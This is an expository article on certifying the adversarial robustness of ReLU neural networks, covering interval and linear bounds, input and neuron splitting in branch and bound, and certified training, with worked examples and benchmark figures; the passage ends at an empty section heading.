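# Raising the certified robustness of neural networks through training and through splitting the verification problem

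## What it means to certify an input, and how bounds are computed

Certifying a neural network's robustness at a particular input means proving that no change to that input, up to a stated size, can alter the network's correct prediction. This matters because image classifiers are prone to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies them. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is changed. Testing can find individual failures like this one, but it cannot show that none are left, because even a small image has far too many slightly altered versions to try.

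Whether a proof is found for an input depends on both the network and the proof method, so there are two ways to certify a larger share of inputs. Engineers can train the network to make it easier to verify, or they can split a verification problem that fails as a whole into smaller problems that can be solved separately. Both approaches rely on fast methods for bounding the network's output over a region of inputs, and much of the work in this field deals with how loose those bounds are.

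### The property to prove

A classifier f gives every class i a score f_i(x) and predicts the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an input with correct class y. The usual model of an attacker allows any input x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in every coordinate. These inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, which is a box. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets every colour value shift independently by up to eight of its 255 steps. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 such values, so the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners.

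The network is robust at x₀ if class y keeps the highest score everywhere in the box. It helps to work with margins. The margin against another class i is

m_i(x) = f_y(x) − f_i(x),

and De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, states certification in these terms: the minimum of every margin over the box must be positive. A verifier (a program that looks for the proof) does not have to find that minimum. Any provable lower bound on it will do, so long as the bound itself is positive. If the bound comes out negative, nothing follows, because the true minimum may still lie above zero.

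Such a certificate is deterministic and covers every point of the box. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses the votes to derive a guarantee that holds only with high probability. De Palma notes that it works best for perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm (ordinary Euclidean distance), and its ℓ∞ results on standard image benchmarks are weaker than those of deterministic methods.

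### Why exact answers are expensive

These networks use the ReLU activation, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and it then passes the value on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear program finds the smallest margin quickly. However, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a solver may have to check every combination of active and inactive states, which for a network with n ReLUs means 2ⁿ subproblems. They also argue that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network.

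Deciding whether a region contains an input with a forbidden output is NP-complete, as originally claimed, but the original proof had gaps. A certificate is a proof that the region contains no such input. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, observe that Katz and colleagues proposed to guess a violating input and check it, without showing that the guessed numbers stay short enough to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the ReLU states and solve the rest by linear programming. They also show that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLU states, and a ReLU that cannot change state within the box does not add to it.

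Verifiers handle this in two ways. A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time, usually by branch and bound, which splits the problem wherever a bound is too loose. An incomplete verifier computes one fast bound and returns "unknown" when that bound is not positive. Its proofs are just as valid, but it finds fewer of them. Complete verifiers run incomplete ones inside their loop, so both benefit from a better fast bound. Solvers have become faster over the years, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still describes hard cases as often infeasible within a reasonable compute budget.

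### Interval bounds

The cheapest incomplete verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP). It carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each box as a centre μ and a half-width r, both vectors. At the input, μ = x₀ and every entry of r equals ε. An affine layer z = Wx + b (a fully connected layer or a convolution) turns them into

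μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because a negative weight swaps which end of an input's interval pushes the output down, while the width it contributes stays the same. The neuron's bounds are then l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. For a ReLU the rule is simpler still: since the function never decreases, the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

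Gowal and colleagues also fold the subtraction of class scores into the last layer's weights, so that they can bound the margin directly. This is more precise than bounding each score separately and then subtracting. Suppose a hidden neuron has output a between 0 and 1, the correct class scores 2a, and the other class scores a. Bounding the scores separately gives a worst-case margin of 0 − 1 = −1. Folding in the subtraction gives a margin of 2a − a = a, and its lower bound of 0 is exact.

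That trick repairs the last layer only. Everywhere else IBP treats the neurons of a layer as if they could reach their extreme values independently of one another. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show the damage. Let its margin be

m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.25,  with x in [−1, 1].

The exact answer takes one line. For x ≤ 0 both ReLUs output zero and m = 0.25. Between 0 and 0.5 the margin climbs as x + 0.25, and from 0.5 onwards it stays at 0.75. The smallest margin is 0.25, so the network is robust on the whole interval. IBP arrives at something else:

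| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| input x | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| first neuron before ReLU, x | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| second neuron before ReLU, x − 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | [−1.5, 0.5] |
| first neuron after ReLU | 0.5 | 0.5 | [0, 1] |
| second neuron after ReLU | 0.25 | 0.25 | [0, 0.5] |
| margin m | 0.5 | 0.75 | [−0.25, 1.25] |

The lower bound is −0.25, so IBP cannot certify this input, even though the network is robust there. Every interval before the last row is exact, and the error comes from combining them. A margin of −0.25 would require the first ReLU to output 0, which happens only when x ≤ 0, and the second to output 0.5, which happens only when x = 1. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying neural decoders for wireless transmission, attributes this kind of error to IBP discarding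 the correlations among layer outputs. Here that makes the margin's interval three times as wide as its true range after a single hidden layer. In a deep network the excess builds up from layer to layer, and the bounds often become useless.

### Linear bounds

A tighter family of verifiers keeps some of the correlation by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the input where IBP would use a constant. Affine layers pass such functions on exactly. A ReLU with l ≥ 0 is the identity over the region, and one with u ≤ 0 is the constant zero, so these stable neurons cause no loss. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, enclose it between two straight lines:

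s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  for any slope s between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the function's values at l and u. The lower line passes through the origin with slope s. Every s in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so the choice of s affects only how tight the bound is.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin. To get a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each neuron that enters with a positive weight by that neuron's lower line, and each neuron that enters with a negative weight by its chord. Repeating this through every layer leaves one linear function of the input, c·x + d, that lies below the margin throughout the box. Its minimum over the box is c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖₁, where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

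In the example both neurons are unstable. The first enters with weight +1, so its lower line s·x applies. The second enters with weight −1 and has bounds −1.5 and 0.5, so the chord applies: 0.5(x − 0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25x + 0.25. Putting these together gives

m(x) ≥ s·x − (0.25x + 0.25) + 0.25 = (s − 0.25)·x,

and over [−1, 1] the smallest value of the right-hand side is −|s − 0.25|.

The output bound therefore depends on s. A slope of 0 gives −0.25, no better than IBP, and a slope of 1 gives −0.75, which is worse. According to Le and colleagues, DeepPoly, a widely used verifier of this kind, picks whichever of these two slopes gives the smaller area of over-approximation. This area is a common measure of error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a neuron's relaxation error as the area between the linear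 bounds and the true function. For the first neuron in the example, the two slopes give equal areas but one gives a much better output bound, so a neuron's local error is an imperfect guide to its effect on the margin. Xu and colleagues instead adjust the slopes by gradient steps on the output bound itself, which in the example leads to s = 0.25 and a bound of exactly 0.

The bound of 0 is still not positive, so the input stays uncertified. Using the "triangle" relaxation, which takes more computation, does not help. It keeps both lower lines, slope 0 and slope 1, at the same time and hands the result to a linear-programming solver, which also returns 0, at x = 0. This agrees with a result that Xu and colleagues cite, that the best slopes can match the linear program when the neurons' intervals are held fixed. Their method can sometimes give a tighter bound than the linear program because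 it also tightens the intermediate intervals, but in this network those are already exact. The remaining looseness comes from relaxing each neuron separately, and on real networks it can be large. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) report that the largest radius the full linear program can certify is usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius complete verification can certify.

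### Attacks and adversarial training

Attacks bound the smallest margin from above. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts from a random point in the box, takes a step in the direction that raises the network's loss, moves the point back into the box if it has left, and repeats. A misclassified point is a counterexample to robustness, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight for which PGD found no counterexample within a radius of 0.1, using 200 steps from each of ten random starts. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within that radius that made the network classify the image as a two.

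For each training image, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed image that PGD found. The ideal objective would be the worst loss anywhere in the box, which an attack can underestimate but never overestimate. Networks trained this way resist attacks well but are extremely hard to certify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that reimplements the main training methods in one code base, reports a PGD-trained network that classifies 88.67% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and withstands attack on 72.41% at radius 2/255. The verifier certified none of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, and the paper lists the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero.

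Ten images is a small sample. A network with a true certification rate of 25% would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. But the same thing happened for two adversarial training methods in all five of the benchmark's settings, so the conclusion that these networks are hard to certify looks safe, even if the exact figure is unreliable. Certified training, which puts a verifier's bounds into the training loss, is meant to close this gap.

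### Three accuracies and three outcomes

Papers in this area report up to three numbers for a network. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust within ε. Adversarial accuracy is the share on which a given attack finds no misclassified perturbation. The share on which the network is actually robust lies between certified and adversarial accuracy. Both of these also depend on how they are measured, since a better verifier or a longer time limit raises certified accuracy and a stronger attack lowers adversarial accuracy.

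The usual test settings are MNIST (handwritten digits) at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet (64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes) at 1/255. Most comparisons use the CNN7 architecture, which has seven convolutional and linear layers. Batch normalisation (a rescaling of the layer's outputs) and a ReLU follow every layer but the last. Mao and colleagues say the network has more than ten million parameters. With standard training, which ignores perturbations, it reaches a natural accuracy of 99.50% on MNIST, 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

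Each test input that the network classifies correctly is either certified by a verifier, broken by an attack, or left undecided when time runs out. The certified share is the reported certified accuracy, the broken share is natural minus adversarial accuracy, and the undecided share is adversarial minus certified accuracy. The table gives these shares for the networks that Mao and colleagues trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method whose loss combines a PGD attack with IBP bounds. All figures are percentages of the test set.

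| Setting | Misclassified | Broken by attack | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.26 | 4.19 | 0.65 | 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 21.18 | 11.13 | 3.28 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.72 | 18.26 | 0.61 | 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 64.03 | 7.48 | 0.76 | 27.73 |

Better verification can change the status only of undecided inputs, because a broken input has a counterexample, which rules out a valid proof, and a certified input already has a proof. Mao and colleagues ran three verifiers of increasing strength on the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. On the MTL-IBP network, plain IBP certifies 0.62% of test images, CROWN-IBP, which applies linear bounds on top of interval ones, certifies 23.31%, and the complete verifier MN-BaB certifies 64.41%. The weights are the same in all three cases, and the broken share stays at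 11.13% while the undecided share falls from 67.07% to 44.38% to 3.28%. The choice of verifier hardly matters for a network trained on IBP bounds alone, where the same three methods certify 54.22%, 54.57% and 55.99%.

The inputs left undecided tend to be hard for any current verifier. When Mao and colleagues compared two branch-and-bound systems, MN-BaB and OVAL, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the two disagreed on 15 of 10,000 images. An undecided input may also be one where the network is not robust but the attack failed to find the perturbation. Certified accuracy counts all undecided inputs against the network. Gowal and colleagues, who allowed ten minutes per image before falling back on a weaker linear program, say that their verified error rates may be too high for this reason.

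Training changes the network, and so changes the numbers of certified, broken, undecided and misclassified inputs. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, switching from pure IBP training to MTL-IBP raises natural accuracy from 67.49% to 78.82% and certified accuracy from 55.99% to 64.41%. The broken share barely changes, from 11.39% to 11.13%, while the undecided share grows from 0.11% to 3.28%. For the PGD-trained network, 16.26% of inputs are broken and close to 72% are undecided.

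These figures also show how much each approach could still gain. A perfect verifier with unlimited time would add at most 3.28 points to the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 and 0.61 points at 8/255, where the network misclassifies nearly half the test images even without an attack. It could add up to 72 points to the adversarially trained network, but no existing verifier comes close to that within the time limit.

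## Splitting the input region during verification

For the small example network, interval bounds gave a smallest margin of −0.25 and linear bounds gave 0, while the true value is 0.25. Both bounds are loose because they must hold on the whole interval [−1, 1]. On a shorter interval, each neuron varies less, so the same method makes a smaller error. Input splitting therefore cuts the region into smaller boxes and tries to verify each one separately, without changing the network.

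### The branch-and-bound algorithm

Branch and bound is the procedure that organises the cutting. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe it in general form and show that several older verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases. For a single margin it runs as follows:

1. Start a list of open boxes that contains only the whole region.
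2. Take one box off the list. Compute a lower bound on the margin over that box, and evaluate the margin itself at a few points inside.
3. If the margin is zero or negative at one of those points, stop. The point is a counterexample.
4. If the lower bound is positive, the box is finished.
5. Otherwise, cut the box into parts and add them to the list.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the list is empty. In that case the proof is complete.

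If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown". A classifier with ten classes has nine margins, which a verifier can check one by one. Bunel and colleagues instead extend the network with layers that output the smallest margin.

The separate proofs together form a proof for the whole region because every cut replaces a box with parts that cover it. The finished and open boxes therefore always cover every input the attacker may choose. Once no box is open, each of these inputs lies in a finished box, and that box's bound shows that the input's margin is positive. Neighbouring boxes can share a face without invalidating the proof.

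Bunel and colleagues always take the box with the lowest bound next. The order matters mostly when a counterexample exists, since a good order lets the verifier find it sooner. If there is no counterexample, the verifier has to close every box to complete the proof, whatever the order.

Here is the algorithm on the example network, m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.25, with IBP as the bounding method and every cut at the midpoint:

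| Box | First neuron after ReLU | Second neuron after ReLU | IBP interval for m | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.25, 1.25] | cut at 0 |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0.25, 0.25] | finished |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.25, 1.25] | cut at 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0] | [0.25, 0.75] | finished |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.25, 1.25] | finished |

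The lower bound is 0.25 on all three finished boxes, so the verifier has certified the input after five runs of IBP. The first cut is enough to certify the left half, but it leaves the bound on the right half unchanged at −0.25.

IBP is still not exact on the last box. Both neurons are active there, so the margin is x − (x − 0.5) + 0.25 = 0.75 throughout, but IBP returns [0.25, 1.25] because it again ignores the correlation between the neurons. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) call this the dependency problem in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, and their solver reduces it with linear bounds. In the example, on [0, 1], the first neuron is always active and the chord for the second is 0.5x. Linear bounds therefore give m(x) ≥ x − 0.5x + 0.25 ≥ 0.25, so one cut at 0 is enough, one fewer than with IBP.

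Repeated splitting eventually verifies the property or finds a counterexample, provided the smallest margin m* is not zero. IBP's error on a box is at most C·w, where w is the length of the box's longest edge and C is a constant that depends on the weights. If m* is positive, IBP therefore verifies every box with w < m*/C. In the example, C = 1 and m* = 0.25, so the guarantee applies to intervals shorter than 0.25, which repeated halving would reach with 16 equal pieces. The algorithm needed only three pieces because it stops splitting wherever the bound is already positive. If m* is negative, every point in a small enough box around a violating point is also a violation, so any sample from that box is a counterexample.

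*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) accordingly lists IBP with repeated bisection as a complete verifier. The argument fails when m* is exactly zero, because the bounds can then keep approaching zero without ever giving an answer. Kern and colleagues do not claim completeness for their input-splitting solver.

### Choosing the coordinate to cut

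When a network has more than one input, the verifier must pick a coordinate before each split, and the usual rules then halve the box along that coordinate.

The simplest rule is to halve the longest edge. This needs almost no computation and guarantees that boxes shrink in every direction, but it doesn't account for how much each input affects the network. Suppose a neuron computes 10x₁ + 0.1x₂ on a box with edges of length 1 and 2. The neuron's interval has width 10.2. Halving the longer edge narrows it by 0.1, while halving the shorter one narrows it by 5. On an ℓ∞ ball, all edges start out equal, so the rule splits the coordinates in turn.

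Gradients are a better guide to which coordinate to split. ReluVal, an input-splitting verifier from 2018, ranks coordinates by their influence on the output. Bunel and colleagues describe this measure as based on the gradient of the output with respect to the input. A gradient-based measure would favour x₁ in the example above.

Bunel and colleagues' own rule, BaBSB, estimates the benefit of each cut directly. It halves the box along each coordinate in turn, computes a quick lower bound for both halves, and selects the coordinate whose worse half has the highest bound. Computing the quick bound takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. The verifier uses this bound only to choose the coordinate, then bounds the two new boxes properly with a linear-programming solver.

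Scoring a cut by its worse half can miss progress. In the example network, the first cut leaves the worse half at −0.25 under IBP, so the rule would record no progress even though half the region is finished. Bunel and colleagues mention scoring by the better half, or by the product of the two bounds, as alternatives. Boetius and colleagues score the better half, with IBP as the quick estimate. A rule that follows estimates alone could also skip some coordinate indefinitely, but the convergence argument needs every edge to shrink. Boetius and colleagues therefore include a rule that cuts the longest edge at every k-th level and follows the estimates at the others, and they prove that their algorithm is complete with this rule.

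### Results on small networks

The standard test for input splitting is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks take five sensor-based inputs, pass them through six layers of 50 ReLUs and score five possible manoeuvres. Bunel and colleagues ran their verifiers on 188 properties of these networks, using one processor core and a limit of two hours per property. Reluplex, the best of the existing tools, settled 149 properties (79.26%) within the two-hour limit. BaBSB settled 185 (98.40%) within one hour, and it reached 79.26% about a hundred times faster than Reluplex. Some of that speedup may come from software, since BaBSB solved its linear programs with the commercial solver Gurobi, while Reluplex used a free solver that is potentially slower.

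The paper's own variants are easier to compare. BaB differs from BaBSB only in cutting the longest edge, and it examined about ten times as many boxes on a subset of 20 properties. A third variant, reluBaB, fixes ReLU states instead of cutting the input and performed about as well as BaB. These results suggest that the kind of split mattered less on this problem than the rule for choosing it.

Careful bounding also helped. Bunel and colleagues recompute the bounds of every hidden neuron on each new box, which is slow. BaBSB spent 1.81 seconds per box on average, while Planet, an older verifier, spent 1.5 milliseconds per subproblem. But tight bounds settle boxes with less splitting, and BaBSB finished far more properties within the time limit.

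Input splitting can perform poorly even when there are few inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built 81 test problems with 5, 10 or 25 inputs in which the neurons of a layer are strongly correlated, and the two input-splitting methods performed worst on them. In another set of 27 problems, properties that held or failed by a wide margin were easy for nearly every solver, while those close to the boundary were hard. This is consistent with the condition w < m*/C, since a smaller margin requires smaller boxes.

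### Why input splitting fails on images

Cutting every edge of a region into k pieces produces kᵈ boxes, where d is the number of inputs. Halving each edge once gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. The algorithm does not have to cut everywhere, so these counts alone do not rule the method out. Whether it is practical depends on how much a single cut achieves.

If a first-layer neuron weights all its inputs equally, its half-width under IBP is a sum of equal terms, one per input. Halving the range of one input halves one of these terms, which narrows the neuron's interval by 10% when there are five inputs but by only about 0.016% when there are 3,072.

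More cuts do not help much, because the number of boxes doubles with every level of cutting. Twenty levels give 2²⁰ boxes, a little over a million. With five inputs, that is enough to halve every edge four times, to a sixteenth of its original length. With 3,072 inputs, twenty levels can halve at most 20 of a box's edges, and the other 3,052 keep their full length. A million bound computations then make the neuron's interval only about 0.33% narrower.

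Splitting the input is no more effective with convolutional layers. A neuron with a 3-by-3 window on a colour image reads only 27 values, so halving the range of one narrows the neuron's interval by almost 2% if the weights are equal. But each value falls in at most nine windows, and the split does nothing for neurons elsewhere in the layer. The obstacle would disappear if the margin depended on only a few pixels, or if the attacker could change only a few, because a good selection rule would find those pixels and the problem would behave like one with a small input.

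Choosing a cut also takes more computation as the number of input coordinates grows. BaBSB needs two bound estimates per coordinate, or 10 per cut for ACAS Xu and 6,144 for CIFAR-10. Bunel and colleagues give this as one reason the method fails on large inputs. Their other reason is that a large network also has many unstable neurons, so input coordinates are only a small share of the places where a verifier could split.

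Their MNIST experiment supports this but also shows that avoiding input splits is not enough by itself. They used networks with 784 inputs and selected problems that a mixed-integer programming solver could finish within 100 seconds. BaBSB solved some of these but did significantly worse than the solver. Four tools that split neuron states, Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB, solved none in 100 seconds. The branch-and-bound method that beat the mixed-integer solver on these problems also splits neuron states, choosing them with a rule that takes little compute. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, also consider neuron splitting more effective for large networks, citing the work of Bunel and colleagues.

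"Splitting the input" can also mean dividing the pixels of one image between two classifiers, whereas branch and bound divides the set of allowed images. Dual randomized smoothing, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, downsamples an image into two smaller sub-images and applies randomized smoothing to each. The aim is again to reduce the effect of dimension, since the largest ℓ2 radius that ordinary smoothing can certify shrinks like 1/√d for an input with d values. Xia and colleagues prove a limit for their method that shrinks like 1/√m + 1/√n, where the sub-images have m and n values and m + n = d. With equal halves this is still proportional to 1/√d, so the method improves only the constant. Like other smoothing certificates, these are not comparable with the deterministic ℓ∞ proofs discussed here.

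### Problems with few inputs

Input splitting remains useful for the many networks outside image classification that have only a few inputs. Regardless of size, it also helps with both ReLU and smooth activations such as tanh. A ReLU can be split into an active and an inactive case, each of which is linear, but a smooth activation can't. Shrinking the input box still helps with smooth activations because any smooth function is nearly linear on a small enough interval.

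A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation, with time and position as its inputs. Its residual measures how badly its output violates the equation at a given point. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2024) certifies an upper bound on the residual over the entire domain. The method extends linear bounds to the derivatives of a tanh network and divides the domain into boxes. It repeatedly takes the box where the certified bound is furthest from the extreme values found by sampling and halves it along every coordinate at once, which makes four pieces when there are two inputs.

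One of the four test cases, a network that models how contaminants spread in groundwater, shows why sampling is not enough. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points but 21.09 among a million. The certified upper bound is 21.34, so it is nearly tight.

The price is running time. That certificate took two million splits and about four weeks on a laptop. For Burgers' equation, a standard test problem from fluid dynamics, Eiras and colleagues also compared bounding methods under an equal limit of 10,000 seconds:

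| Bounding method | Splits completed | Certified bound on squared residual |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 5,000,000 | 2,780 |
| Linear bounds, fully backward | 19,000 | 178 |
| Linear bounds, Eiras and colleagues' version | 130,000 | 13.0 |

IBP made by far the most splits and ended with the worst bound. The fully backward method is slower per box and completed too few splits. Even the best of these results is far above 0.018, the largest value found by sampling. Two million splits, which took about three days, lowered the bound to 0.103. Even with only two inputs, the problem evidently takes a lot of computation when the bound on each box is loose, and Eiras and colleagues name running time as a main limitation.

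Probabilistic verification determines how likely the network is to behave correctly when its inputs follow a known distribution. For many distributions, the probability of a box has a simple formula. Boetius and colleagues add up the probabilities of the boxes on which they have proved the property, which gives a lower bound on the probability of correct behavior. Subtracting the total probability of the boxes on which they have proved a violation from 1 gives an upper bound. In the example network with x uniform on [−1, 1], the first cut shows that the margin is positive with probability at least one half. The bounds are valid even before the run finishes, and the algorithm works first on the open boxes with the most probability. On a robustness study of ACAS Xu, Boetius and colleagues report a mean running time of 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool.

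Control systems often have few state variables, but a controller acts repeatedly, and looseness in the bounds carries over from one time step to the next. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) unrolls the controller and the system's equations of motion into a single graph that covers all the time steps. The algorithm can split the range of a state variable at any step, which tightens the bounds on every equation that uses the variable. Splitting only the initial state would shrink the ranges at later steps indirectly. The algorithm can also fix the states of the controller's neurons.

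### Reusing earlier work

An ordinary verifier starts from scratch on each new problem, even one that is almost the same as the last. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the cuts when a network changes slightly after verification, for example through rounding of its weights. The old boxes still cover the region, so the tool, IVAN, can begin with a tree built from the old one, without the cuts that helped little the first time, and recompute the bounds for the new network. In the running example, a verifier that began with the three finished boxes would need three runs of IBP instead of five. Ugare and colleagues report an average speedup of 3.8 times on ACAS Xu with input splitting.

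In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) combine input cuts with Marabou, a verifier that fixes ReLU states inside each box, and keep the logical facts it finds. Whenever Marabou finds that a combination of states cannot lead to a violation, it records that combination as a conflict. In the example network, the first neuron is inactive only when x ≤ 0 and the second is active only when x ≥ 0.5, so "first inactive, second active" is a conflict on [−1, 1]. It is also a conflict on [0, 1], because that box lies inside [−1, 1]. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that, in general, a conflict stays valid as long as the network is the same and neither the input region nor the set of forbidden outputs gains any points.

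This suits input splitting because every part lies inside the box it came from. Their procedure gives Marabou five seconds for the whole region. If Marabou doesn't finish in that time, the procedure halves the region's longest edge and tries both parts with a limit 1.5 times as long, passing on all the conflicts found so far. A SAT solver, a program for true-or-false constraints, checks each new combination of states against the inherited conflicts. It can discard the combination or deduce the state of another neuron. With the conflict above, fixing the first neuron as inactive forces the second to be inactive too.

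Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on a spacecraft docking system with four state variables. Training a safety certificate for its controller produced 680 verification queries, of which 189 needed no splitting. On the other 491, adding reuse to the verifier cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times. The verifier solved all 491 with reuse but timed out on two without it. Only reuse differed between the runs, so the comparison isolates its effect well, though only for one application. Excluding the easy queries barely inflates the speedup, because none of them can have taken more than five seconds. The verifier recorded an average of only 7.9 conflicts per query, which led to 1.7 deductions, so a single deduction can presumably remove a large part of the search.

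Conflicts also remain valid when the whole box shrinks, as in a search for the largest radius at which an image is still robust. Elsaleh and colleagues ran such searches for 1,000 MNIST images on a small fully connected network. Passing conflicts from larger radii to smaller ones sped up the searches by a factor of 1.35 and raised the number completed within the time limit from 160 to 185.

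## Splitting neuron states, and training networks that need fewer splits

Halving the range of one pixel barely changes any bound in an image classifier. Neuron splitting instead targets the relaxation error of an unstable ReLU. The verifier separately handles the case where the ReLU's input is at least zero and the case where it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in both cases, so the error from relaxing it disappears, however many pixels feed into it. The rest of the branch-and-bound loop stays the same.

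### One split in the example network

Linear bounds on the whole interval gave m(x) ≥ (s − 0.25)·x for the example network, and the best slope, s = 0.25, gave a bound of exactly 0. Much of the trouble comes from the chord of the second neuron, ReLU(x − 0.5), which at x = 0.5 lies 0.375 above the true value. Splitting this neuron removes the chord:

- If the neuron is inactive, it outputs 0, so m(x) ≥ s·x + 0.25. With s = 0 the bound is 0.25.
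- If the neuron is active, it outputs x − 0.5, so m(x) ≥ s·x − (x − 0.5) + 0.25 = (s − 1)·x + 0.75. With s = 1 the bound is 0.75.

Both bounds are positive, which certifies the input. The first neuron is still relaxed in both cases, but each case has its own slope. Using s = 0 in the active case would give a bound of only −0.25, which is too low to certify the input.

Splitting the first neuron, ReLU(x), works less well. The inactive case gives the bound m(x) ≥ −0.25x, and the active case gives m(x) ≥ 0.75x. Even if the verifier uses x ≤ 0 in the inactive case and x ≥ 0 in the active case, both lower bounds are 0, so it has to split again.

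### Why this suits images, and where it stops working

Splitting on a neuron's state restricts a weighted sum that the network itself computes from all the pixels the neuron reads, so one split can constrain thousands of input dimensions at once, whereas an input split restricts only one pixel. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) both use ReLU splitting instead of input splitting because it is more efficient when inputs have many dimensions.

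Neuron splitting also always finishes, because the bound is exact once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron. But input splitting can go on forever if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

Reaching that end may take too many splits, though, since U unstable neurons allow up to 2ᵁ cases. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban use an MNIST network with roughly 230,000 ReLUs. If only 1% of them were unstable for some image, there would be up to 2²³⁰⁰ cases, and checking them all would be no more feasible than cutting every pixel. The method is practical only if the bounds turn positive after a small number of splits. Ferrari and colleagues point out that this gets harder as networks grow, because each split removes only one source of error and a larger share of the error remains. Two remedies are to make each split tighten the bounds more and to train networks to have fewer unstable neurons.

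### Slopes and multipliers

Most current verifiers for image classifiers build on α,β-CROWN. Here α denotes the slopes of the lower lines, and β denotes the multipliers that enforce the splits. The verifier adjusts both by gradient steps.

The multipliers are necessary because the verifier minimizes each linear bound over the whole box, including points that the split has excluded. In the case where a neuron with input z is inactive, z ≤ 0, so the term β·z is at most zero for any β ≥ 0, and adding it to a lower bound leaves the bound valid. At excluded points, where z > 0, the same term raises the expression, so the minimum moves away from them. In the active case, the verifier adds −β·z instead.

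Optimizing β gives the bounds of 0 when the verifier splits the first neuron of the example. The inactive case becomes −0.25x + βx, whose minimum over [−1, 1] is −|β − 0.25|, so the best choice is β = 0.25. The active case becomes 0.75x − βx, and the best choice is β = 0.75.

In a deeper network the verifier works backwards through the layers and adds these terms as it reaches each split neuron. The result is again one linear function of the input, with coefficients c and constant d that depend on all the slopes and multipliers. On the ℓ∞ ball the bound is

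max over α in [0, 1] and β ≥ 0 of  c(α, β)·x₀ − ε‖c(α, β)‖₁ + d(α, β).

Every allowed choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the gradient steps at any time without risking a false proof. The computation also runs well on graphics processors, which can bound many subproblems in parallel.

### Constraints on several neurons at once

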